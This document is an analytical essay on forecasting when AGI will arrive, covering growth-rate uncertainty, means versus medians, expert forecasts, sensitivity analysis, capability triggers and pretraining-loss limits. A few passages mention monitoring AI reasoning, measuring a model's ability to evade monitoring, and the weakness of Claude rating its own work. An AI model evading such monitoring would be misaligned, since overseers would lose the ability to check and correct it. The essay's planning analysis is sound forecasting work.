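Ord warns that most people treat a named year as a deadline, after which they feel free to complain that nothing has happened. They may also dismiss everyone associated with the date. But if AGI does arrive in 2027, the title of AI 2027 will look like a successful prediction, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought in April 2025 that a later date was more likely than not.

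### Averaging over growth rates

Reporting the mean instead of the mode avoids some of these problems but creates others, because averaging the outcomes of different growth rates gives a different result from averaging the rates first. Suppose AI's time horizon is equally likely to double every 89 days or every 196 days, the fastest and slowest of METR's January estimates. After five years, the horizon would be about 1.5 million times as long in the fast case and 640 times as long in the slow one, for a mean of about 750,000.

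The fast case has 4.1 doublings a year and the slow case 1.9. Averaging these rates before calculating growth gives about three doublings a year, or 14.9 over five years, which is a multiple of about 31,000. Averaging the doubling times instead gives 142.5 days and a five-year multiple of only about 7,200.

The gap between 750,000 and 31,000 is an example of Jensen's inequality. For any convex function f, which is one whose graph bends upwards, and any uncertain quantity X:

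average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X)

A straight line between two points on such a graph lies above the curve. Averaging the two results gives the midpoint of the line, while using the average input gives the point on the curve directly below it. Exponential growth curves upwards steeply, so the gap widens quickly over time. With these two rates, the expected multiple is 1.3 times the multiple at the average rate after one year, 2.5 times after two, 24 times after five and about 1,200 times after ten.

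The same inequality makes the expected date later. Ten doublings take 2.4 years in the fast case and 5.4 in the slow one, an average of 3.9 years, but just under 3.4 years at the average rate. Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the expected level of AI five years from now, but delays the expected date of reaching ten doublings by more than six months. A forecaster could make AI progress sound faster than the central trend by reporting the expected level, or slower by reporting the expected date.

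Nearly all of the expected multiple comes from the fast case. If that case had only a 10% chance, the expected multiple would still be about 150,000, even though there would be a 90% chance that the true multiple was 640. The average is the right number for an insurer whose losses rise in proportion to AI's capability, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what five years from now will probably look like.

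### When the mean date is infinite

Li and colleagues proved that the average date of a singularity can be infinite. Under ordinary exponential growth, the average date of reaching a finite threshold can also be infinite if the growth rate could be close to zero. With N doublings left and a rate of g doublings a year, the wait is N / g years, which grows without limit as g approaches zero.

Suppose AGI is ten doublings away and the rate is equally likely to be anything between zero and five doublings a year. The median wait is four years. There is a 10% chance of waiting more than 20 years, because the rate could be below half a doubling a year, and a 1% chance of waiting more than 200, because it could be below a twentieth. In general, the chance of waiting longer than t years is 2/t, for t of at least 2. Waits of 20 to 200 years add 4.6 years to the mean, waits of 200 to 2,000 years add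 another 4.6, and every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite.

Setting a minimum growth rate makes the mean wait finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the minimum chosen. If the forecaster rules out anything slower than one doubling in 20 years, the mean wait is 9.3 years. If the limit is one doubling in 2,000 years, the mean is 18.4 years. The median is about four years in both cases. The difference between these two near-stagnant rates matters little to anyone planning for the next few decades, yet it roughly doubles the mean.

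Whether the mean is finite depends on how quickly the probability falls as the growth rate approaches zero. Suppose the chance that the rate is below some small value ε is proportional to ε^a. The chance of waiting longer than t is then proportional to 1/t^a, and the mean is finite only if a is greater than 1. In the example, a is 1, so the mean is infinite. A forecaster who gives any probability to AGI never arriving also has an infinite mean.

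METR's measurements rule out a growth rate near zero today, but an AGI forecast depends on the average rate until the threshold is reached, and progress could stall before then. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that the current approach to AI will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has reason to be wary of quoting a mean date, or to state it only for the scenarios in which AGI arrives before some cutoff.

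### A forecast with two peaks

The mean date can fall in a period when AGI is unlikely to arrive. AGI might arrive in 3.4 years if feedback from AI research is strong, and in 21.5 years if it is weak. (These are the waits for a millionfold increase with feedback exponents of 1.2 and 0.9.) If the two scenarios are equally likely, the mean is 12.4 years, which is about nine years too late for the first and nine years too early for the second.

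The median is no better here. If the two scenarios are equally likely, every date between them counts as a median. The median is 3.4 years if the fast scenario has a 51% chance and 21.5 years if it has a 49% chance. A two-point change in probability therefore moves the headline date by 18 years, although it should hardly change anyone's plans.

A planner who aims for year 12 will be far too late if growth is fast and far too early if it is slow. It makes more sense to prepare for the early date and track how quickly the quantity grows. After two years, it will have grown about 57-fold in the fast scenario and about 12-fold in the slow one, so the planner could probably tell which is happening before committing to anything that assumes a long wait.

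### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord draws a general lesson from distributions like Kokotajlo's. In an essay for Forethought, he says that most people who argue about whether timelines are short or long should instead have broad timelines, meaning a distribution that covers all the dates that well-informed people find credible.

A single date can mislead because it hides how uncertain the forecasts are. Experts with different backgrounds still disagree after years of looking at the same evidence, so anyone with a narrow range must be very sure that the others are wrong. The experts' own ranges are also wide. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI compiled in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to 100.

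Disagreement among experts is a good reason to use a range of dates, but the range doesn't need to be as wide as the spread of their forecasts. Some of that spread comes from experts forecasting different milestones, and the 2023 estimates can't reflect anything learned since. Strong new evidence should narrow a distribution even if some experts haven't reacted to it yet.

Ord describes two mistakes that policymakers make when the range of possible AGI dates is wide. Some choose whichever date in the range suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider that outcome credible. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear, but it probably won't until AGI is very close, when only crude emergency measures are left.

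Governments, academics and civil society should therefore do more to hedge against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared. But Ord thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. If AI transforms the world in 2035 instead of 2028, the political leaders, the leading companies and the main technologies may all be different, and plans tailored to today's would then be of little use.

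A late date would also leave time for slow projects. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

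Ord's main example of a slow project is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. He founded it with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. It shows how much a slow project can achieve, but most new organisations never grow like that.

The main reply is that even if the distribution is broad, most people should still focus on short timelines, because work there matters more. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each one makes a larger difference. Planning is easier because the world will be more like today's. Early arrival is also more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce. And preparations for an early date tend to remain useful if AGI comes late, while plans for a late date are often worthless if it comes early.

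An example shows how much that last point matters. Suppose one project helps only if AGI comes within five years, and another helps only if it comes later. At Ord's 20% chance of AGI within five years, the first project is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good when it helps as the second would. If the first project instead kept half its value when AGI came later, it would need to do just over a third more good than the second. For someone who puts the chance at 50%, the first project would be better if it did even slightly more good than the second, without keeping any value when AGI came later.

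So people can share Ord's distribution and still disagree about what to work on. The reply is most convincing for work that transfers well, such as research on controlling AI systems that resemble today's. It is weaker for someone with a rare chance to build an institution or a research field, because the benefit could be ten times larger but can't arrive within two years. Ord is also considering the whole community's mix of projects, which can include slow ones even if most people work on fast ones.

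### Expert dates at the end of 2026

The headline dates of well-known forecasters now range from 2027 to 2040, but they refer to different things.

The AI Futures Project has the earliest forecast. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have said that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away.

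| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 |
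| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Ord's milestone requires large effects on the world, so it could come years after the first milestone in the table even if everyone agreed about the pace of research. Ord's median also predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, unlike the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures dates also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down, for example. The forecasters did not apply this assumption consistently before August. Dropping it can move a forecast from above 50% to below it. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45%.

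Comparing medians can also obscure agreement. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo, who thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and Erdil, whose median for full automation of work is 2040. Their disagreement looks smaller when both estimate the probability of the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, but both think even about 20% is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

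Erdil's median also doesn't show how the probability is spread across years. If an explosion of that kind counts as full automation, Erdil assigns about ten percentage points of probability a year to the next two years, then fewer than three a year, on average, from 2029 until the median in 2040. The most likely single year may well be before 2029, more than a decade before the median.

### Choosing a date to be ready by

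A decision-maker with a whole distribution still has to choose a date. Suppose a government is deciding when its safeguards for AGI should be ready. Each year they are early counts as a loss of one unit, because the government spent money before it had to, and each year they are late counts as a loss of nine, because AGI is in use without safeguards.

Let F be the chance that AGI has arrived by the planned date. Moving the date slightly later saves one unit per year if AGI hasn't arrived by then, which has probability 1 − F, and costs nine units per year if it has, which has probability F. Moving it later is worthwhile as long as 1 − F is greater than 9F. The best date is where the two are equal:

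F = cost of a year early / (cost of a year early + cost of a year late) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

The government should therefore aim for the 10th percentile, the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. If the two costs are equal, the formula gives 50%, the median. The table shows the expected cost of each choice for the lognormal forecast with a median of ten years.

| Date to be ready by | Expected cost if late years cost nine times as much | Expected cost if early and late years cost the same |
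|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years (10th percentile) | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| 3.7 years (mode) | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| 10 years (median) | 30.3 | 11.3 |
| 16.5 years (mean) | 63.1 | 12.6 |

With unequal losses, planning for the median results in twice the loss of planning for the 10th percentile, and planning for the mean results in more than four times as much. Even being ready today, with a loss of 16.5, would be much better than planning for the median. Planning for the mode works well only because the mode is close to the 10th percentile in this distribution.

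The median is the best date to plan around when being early is as bad as being late and the loss grows in proportion to the error. For example, a company that plans to replace its office software once AI reaches some level might lose about as much by switching a year early as by switching a year late. The mean is best if the loss grows with the square of the error, and the mode is best if only an almost exact hit counts.

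Nobody knows that being late is exactly nine times as bad as being early, but the best date is still far earlier than the median if the ratio is roughly half or double that. If being late is four times as bad, the best date is the 20th percentile, which is 4.3 years away in this example. If it is 19 times as bad, the best date is the 5th percentile, 1.9 years away. The best date also doesn't depend on how late the latest scenarios are, so the method works even when the mean is infinite.

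Experts can disagree about the median date without disagreeing about what a cautious government should do, because some of their forecasts are much closer at low percentiles. Kokotajlo's median in early 2026 was eight years before Ord's, but their 10th percentiles were 2027 and about 2029. If being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early, the 10th percentile is the best date to plan for. Erdil's forecast also puts that date before 2029, despite a median of 2040, because it gives a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029.

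A 10th percentile, however, depends on the fastest scenarios, which often have the least evidence. A forecaster who adds a small chance of very strong feedback can move it by years while barely changing the median. It may also leave too little time to prepare. If the safeguards need five years of work, the government can't be ready in 2.8 years and can conclude from the calculation only that it should start now.

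Many decisions depend on the chance that AGI arrives within a certain period, rather than on a particular date. In Ord's example, someone deciding whether to write a five-year book needs only the chance that AGI arrives within five years. A median of 2038 doesn't give them this, because two forecasters with that median could put the chance at 5% and 35%.

### When a best guess is uninformative

Genewein and colleagues claim that if growth is exponential or hyperbolic, a mean or median date may be of little use to a decision-maker. Their claim depends on several premises, some more secure than others.

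1. *Forecasters don't know the growth rate precisely.* This is true, and they know even less about whether the rate will keep rising, hold steady or fall.
2. *Exponential and hyperbolic growth magnify the error.* This is true of how advanced AI will be on a given date, but true of the arrival date only if the feedback exponent is uncertain too.
3. *The resulting distribution is too wide or lopsided for one number to describe.* This depends on the threshold. For a threshold two doublings away, METR's fastest and slowest January rates give dates only seven months apart, and a median describes that range well enough for most purposes. For one twenty doublings away, the gap is nearly six years.
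4. *The decision depends on what the number leaves out.* This is a fact about the decision-maker's options and costs, and no growth curve can establish it.

A mean, median or most likely date can mislead a decision-maker when the range of plausible dates is wide and being late does far more harm than being early. A government preparing safeguards against a distant threshold is in this position. A single date does not mislead in this way when the threshold is near and the growth rate is well measured, or when being early and being late are about equally harmful. The mean misleads more often than the median, because a few extremely late scenarios can make the mean infinite without moving the median.

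A central estimate is also useful when the whole plausible range supports the same decision, and Genewein and colleagues use one this way. They estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, so a $1 billion AI workload would cost about $15,000 after eight years. They conclude that the mental work today's AI can do will become cheap and widely available. Even if the $15,000 figure were a hundred times too low, the workload would cost only $1.5 million, and a government planning for cheap AI labour would have little reason to change its plans.

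## How to design forecasts when the growth rate is uncertain

Forecasters can make their uncertainty about growth easier for others to check and use by separating how fast AI is improving now from whether that pace will rise, hold steady or fall. Measurements can narrow down the current doubling time, but the future trend is still mostly a judgement. A forecast should therefore give a probability for each trend and show which dates follow from it.

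### A specimen forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to complete a self-contained software project that takes one person years. The longest time horizon METR had measured by 20 November 2026 was about 40 hours. Three inputs are uncertain:

- The current doubling time is 2.9, 3.6 or 4.3 months, with equal probability. These are METR's November estimate and the two faster ones from January.
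- The threshold is six, eight or ten doublings away, with equal probability. These correspond to about 1.3, 5 and 20 years of one person's work.
- Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (30% probability), the same time (50%) or 10% more (20%).

That makes 27 combinations. The formulas used for the *AI 2027* model give the wait for each one.

| Shape of growth | Weight | Median date | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 |
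|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 30% | July 2028 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Exponential | 50% | April 2029 | 33% | 89% | 100% |
| Slowing | 20% | April 2030 | 11% | 44% | 78% |
| Weighted total | 100% | January 2029 | 46% | 83% | 96% |

The 10th percentile of the weighted total is April 2028 and the 90th is June 2030. That range is too narrow for a real forecast, because each input has only three possible values and progress never stalls. A 10% chance of a permanent stall would lower the probability of AGI by the end of 2029 from 83% to 75%, and the mean date would no longer be finite.

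Readers who disagree with the weights can replace them without rebuilding the model. Someone who gives acceleration 40% and a slowdown 10% gets a 53% chance by the end of 2028 instead of 46%. They couldn't make this adjustment if the forecast published only its median of January 2029.

### Finding the input that matters most

The simplest sensitivity test changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. METR's finding that a single setting could move the AI Futures Model's date from 2028 to 2049 is one example. In the specimen, the middle values give a wait of 28.8 months, and changing only the shape gives waits from 20.5 to 41.2 months.

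A test like this takes no account of how likely each value is, and it explores only the neighbourhood of one starting point. Variance-based sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of combinations. The steps for the shape of growth are:

1. Calculate the wait for every combination, or for many random draws if the inputs are continuous. Find the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the mean is 28.9 months and the variance is 130, so the standard deviation is 11.4 months.
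2. Fix the shape and average the wait over the other inputs. The averages are 20.3 months for accelerating growth, 28.8 for exponential and 42.1 for slowing.
3. Find the variance of those three averages, weighted by the probability of each shape. It is 57.
4. Divide by the total variance. The shape alone accounts for 57/130, or 44%.

An input X explains a share of the variance in the wait T equal to Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T), where E[T | X] is the average wait once X is known. Statisticians call this share a first-order Sobol index.

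A second index, the total effect, also counts the variance that input X causes in combination with other inputs. To calculate it, the forecaster fixes every input except X, measures the remaining variance in the wait, averages this over all settings of the other inputs, and again divides by 130.

| Input | Range when only this input changes | First-order share | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of growth | 21 months | 44% | 54% |
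| Threshold | 14 months | 29% | 39% |
| Current doubling time | 11 months | 16% | 18% |

The total effects add up to more than 100% because they count each interaction once for every input involved. The main interaction is between the shape of growth and the threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, accelerating and slowing growth reach the threshold 11 months apart if it is six doublings away and 34 months apart if it is ten. Changing one input at a time misses this interaction because it tests the shape only at eight doublings.

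The first-order shares also suggest that research on the shape would help more than research on the doubling time. Learning the shape would cut the typical error from 11.4 months to about 8.5, while learning the exact doubling time would cut it only to about 10.4.

The method assumes that the inputs are independent. They may not be, since a very short doubling time today is some evidence that growth is accelerating. The variance of the wait is also undefined if AI never reaches the threshold in some runs. In that case, a forecaster can analyse a yes-or-no result instead, such as whether AI reaches the threshold before 2030.

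### How the wording of a question moves the date

Some inputs come from experts, and their answers depend on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) asked AI researchers about the same milestones in two ways. Some gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. The second way of asking tends to produce later dates.

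Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years for a single definition. That is about as large as the survey's best-known result, a 13-year drop in the median date for high-level machine intelligence since the previous survey a year earlier. Anyone comparing surveys that used different wording could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a change of opinion.

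Answers to the two questions are points on the same curve, so a consistent person's answers have to match. If someone names 2045 as the year with even odds but gives a 35% chance when asked about 2045 directly, at least one answer is wrong. An interviewer can ask both questions, point out any mismatch and let the person revise. In a large survey, the organisers can assign the wordings at random and publish both sets of results, because combining them into one median hides a disagreement of more than a decade.

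### Combining models and revising them

Using several models is safer than using one, provided the forecaster averages their probabilities and not their dates. In the example, the weighted average of the three median waits is 28.7 months, which gives a date of April 2029 without showing the spread. Averaging the probabilities keeps the chance of arrival in early 2028 or after 2030 in the forecast.

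Each model's weight should depend partly on its record. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by backtesting, or making forecasts from old data and checking them against later results. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from a model's release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating, and used it to predict the benchmark score.

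Backtests can eliminate bad methods, but when Epoch AI tested growth curves on later data, several fitted about equally well. Forecasters should give each of those some weight. Agreement between models counts for little unless they use separate inputs, and the three AI Futures methods of August 2026 didn't.

Genewein and colleagues advise readers to look up current estimates of each growth factor instead of relying on those in their report. They also recommend tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what might slow the feedback down. They say this fairly modest effort could bring disproportionate benefits for forecasting.

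Forecasts have to be revised often. Sarma and colleagues consider yearly assessments too infrequent if transformative capabilities could arrive in the late 2020s. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between one yearly forecast and the next.

### Plans that work across several scenarios

Even a well-made forecast may not be enough for a government to decide what to do. Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues want strategies that can serve new objectives, adapt to surprises, and withstand shocks.

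A robust plan is one that performs acceptably in every scenario, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Suppose a government is choosing between three plans, with these losses in arbitrary units:

| Plan | Loss if AGI comes early | Loss if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme now | 20 | 40 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare cheaply now, expand on a warning sign | 35 | 10 |

The third plan is never the best in hindsight, but it is at most 15 units worse than the best plan, while the crash programme can be 40 units worse and waiting can be 80. It also has the lowest expected loss for any probability of early arrival between 13% and 67%, so two ministers who put that probability at 20% and 60% could still choose the same plan.

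The result depends on the losses, which are often as uncertain as the dates, and on whether the government can expand quickly enough once it sees the warning sign. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that events could overtake much of this preparation if those forecasters are right.

Conditional forecasts can help policymakers more directly. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance, so Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how timelines would vary with investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

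### Acting on measured capability instead of a date

A government can also tie its actions to what AI can do, so that it doesn't have to predict when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each policy to its own evidence, with safety and security measures based on AI capabilities and labour policy based on what happens to jobs. Their example triggers for abandoning the assumption of a long timeline are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

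The growth rate still matters because responses take time. If a response takes L months and capability doubles every D months, capability will grow by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the response is ready. The trigger therefore has to be at this level:

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−L/D)

Suppose a response takes twelve months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in that time, so the trigger has to be at a tenth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold, and a trigger at about 30% of the dangerous level is early enough.

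If the dangerous level were a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), the trigger for starting a response would be 51 hours under the slower growth rate and 17 hours under the faster one. The best models had reached 40 hours by November 2026, so the government could still wait if growth were slower, but should already have started if it were faster. In the faster case, a twelve-month response begun in November would be ready almost five months after models reached the dangerous level.

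If the trigger is set at 51 hours and the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the response comes about six months late. If the trigger is set at 17 hours and the true doubling time is seven months, the response is ready 11 months early. When being late is much more harmful than being early, as with safeguards for AGI, planners should set the trigger using the fast end of the plausible range of growth rates.

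Delays in measurement count as part of the response time. If evaluators need three months to test a model and publish the results, the trigger at the faster rate drops from 10% of the dangerous level to about 5.6%. Acceleration has a smaller effect over so short a period. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months, the trigger drops from 10% to 7% without the testing delay.

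A trigger therefore requires knowing the growth rate for only the next year or so, while a date for AGI may require knowing it for the next ten, so the forecaster needs to know much less about the shape of growth. But evaluators must be able to measure capability at the trigger level. METR's earlier tests were unreliable above 16 hours, just short of the 17-hour trigger. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

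### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that AI companies could share, based on pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting unseen text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Companies would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is having a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

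In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and evaluators may not be testing for them yet. Forecasters can therefore use loss as a warning even when nobody knows which ability to look for.

The time available after a warning is very uncertain. OpenAI's models would take 11 months to go from 0.70 to 0.68 at the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2022 to early 2026, but less than seven weeks at the pace since then.

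Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists them.

The most serious one is that loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes after the first stage of training. The summary gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI:

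| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart, which is about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

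Another drawback is that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. Comparing companies is difficult even when nobody is trying to cheat. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's. Each piece is then easier to predict, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic look much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character instead of per piece would remove that distortion. But each company also tests on its own code, so for now only the slopes of the curves are comparable.

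Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models, and so be ready to advance quickly once the limit rose.

We can partly measure how much progress would continue under a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the record score among all such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave similarly, a strict cap on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. A threshold 28 ECI points away would take 3.8 years to reach instead of two, or between 2.7 and 5.7 years across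 the interval. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

The loss curve itself is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits it has little test data. The post expresses doubt that this explains the bend. It also notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all the progress of that period.

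Kaplan would combine several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange suggests. Kaplan's examples are strong evidence that loss shouldn't be the only trigger, but it may still be useful as one of several, particularly for noticing a change in the first stage of training before evaluators know what the new models can do.

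### Measures from inside AI companies

The shape of growth depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can see little of this feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how large the speedup is, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

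IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method behind the first measure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records of July 2026 and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, AI led 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. It was at least an equal collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

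Whether AI has already met the 50% trigger from Sarma and colleagues depends on what "substantially automated" means. If it means that AI leads the work, Anthropic was at about half the required level in August, but if collaboration is enough, the company had easily passed it. A trigger needs to specify both the scale and the level, or the people who have to act will argue about whether it has been met.

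The date when AI leads half of the work also depends on the shape of growth. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If it was just under 1% in February, an exponential through those two points reaches 50% in September 2026, an S-curve in October 2026, and a straight line in February 2027. These dates are close together because the threshold is less than one doubling away. The S-curve is the most natural choice because the share can't exceed 100%.

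The measure's obvious weakness is that Claude rates its own contribution. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its systems to monitor figures like these. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment.

Ord has proposed that companies also report generation times, which would provide another test of the shape of growth. A singularity requires these times to keep shrinking towards zero. If they fell from six months to three and then stayed there, growth could still be very fast, but a hyperbola would be the wrong curve to extend. Companies would need to agree on what counts as a generation, since they release minor updates more often than they train new models from scratch.

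### Whether a broad forecast can be wrong

If a forecast gives a probability of AGI arriving for each year, anyone can score each probability when that year ends, whether or not AGI has arrived. A forecast that says only that AGI will arrive some time between 2028 and 2060 is open to the fair complaint that it lets the forecaster avoid being wrong.

The Brier score is a common way to score probability forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. Two forecasters with the same median can receive very different scores. Suppose both have a median of 2038, but one gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within five years and the other gives it 35%. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, their penalties are 0.0025 and 0.1225. If it does, they are 0.9025 and 0.4225.

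The score also rewards honesty. If the forecaster really believes the probability is p but states q, the expected penalty is:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Stating 50% to be safe therefore worsens the expected score unless the forecaster believes 50%. For a full distribution of dates, the continuous ranked probability score adds up the same squared errors across every possible date.

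A forecast can also lose points for being too broad. Suppose two forecasters both expect four doublings of the time horizon by the end of January 2028, and both use bell curves, one with a standard deviation of half a doubling and the other with one and a half. The logarithmic score rewards the probability density that a forecast placed on the actual outcome, so the narrow forecast scores better if the outcome is within about 0.8 doublings of four. Its density is three times that of the broad forecast at exactly four doublings, but about 400 times lower at six.

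Intermediate predictions let events test a long-range forecast early, but the choice of quantity matters. Starting from 40 hours and 3.6 months per doubling, the three shapes in the specimen forecast give these results:

| Shape of growth | Horizon after one year | Doubling time after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | About 580 hours | 2.4 months | About 55,000 hours |
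| Exponential | About 400 hours | 3.6 months | About 4,100 hours |
| Slowing | About 320 hours | 4.8 months | About 1,600 hours |

After one year, the highest and lowest horizons differ by a factor of only 1.8, which is well within the error range of some past measurements. After two years they differ by a factor of more than 30, but AI may have passed the threshold by then if growth is accelerating. The doubling times already differ by a factor of two after one year, so a forecast should include the expected doubling time as well as the expected horizon.

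Forecasters can then use the result to update the weights. Suppose next year's data are four times as likely under accelerating growth as under exponential growth, and 16 times as likely as under slowing growth. Multiplying each shape's weight by its relative likelihood and rescaling the total to 100% raises the weight on accelerating growth from 30% to about 69%, and lowers exponential growth from 50% to about 29% and slowing growth from 20% to about 3%. Real data would usually favour one shape less clearly, because it is difficult to estimate a doubling time from a single year of releases.

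AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters can't build a track record from that event alone. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whether forecasters are well calibrated, for example whether events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Dozens of short-range predictions about time horizons, automation and research speed could supply that record within a few years. The record would show who understands the current pace of AI, but a forecaster could do well on every one of these predictions and still assume the wrong growth curve for later years.
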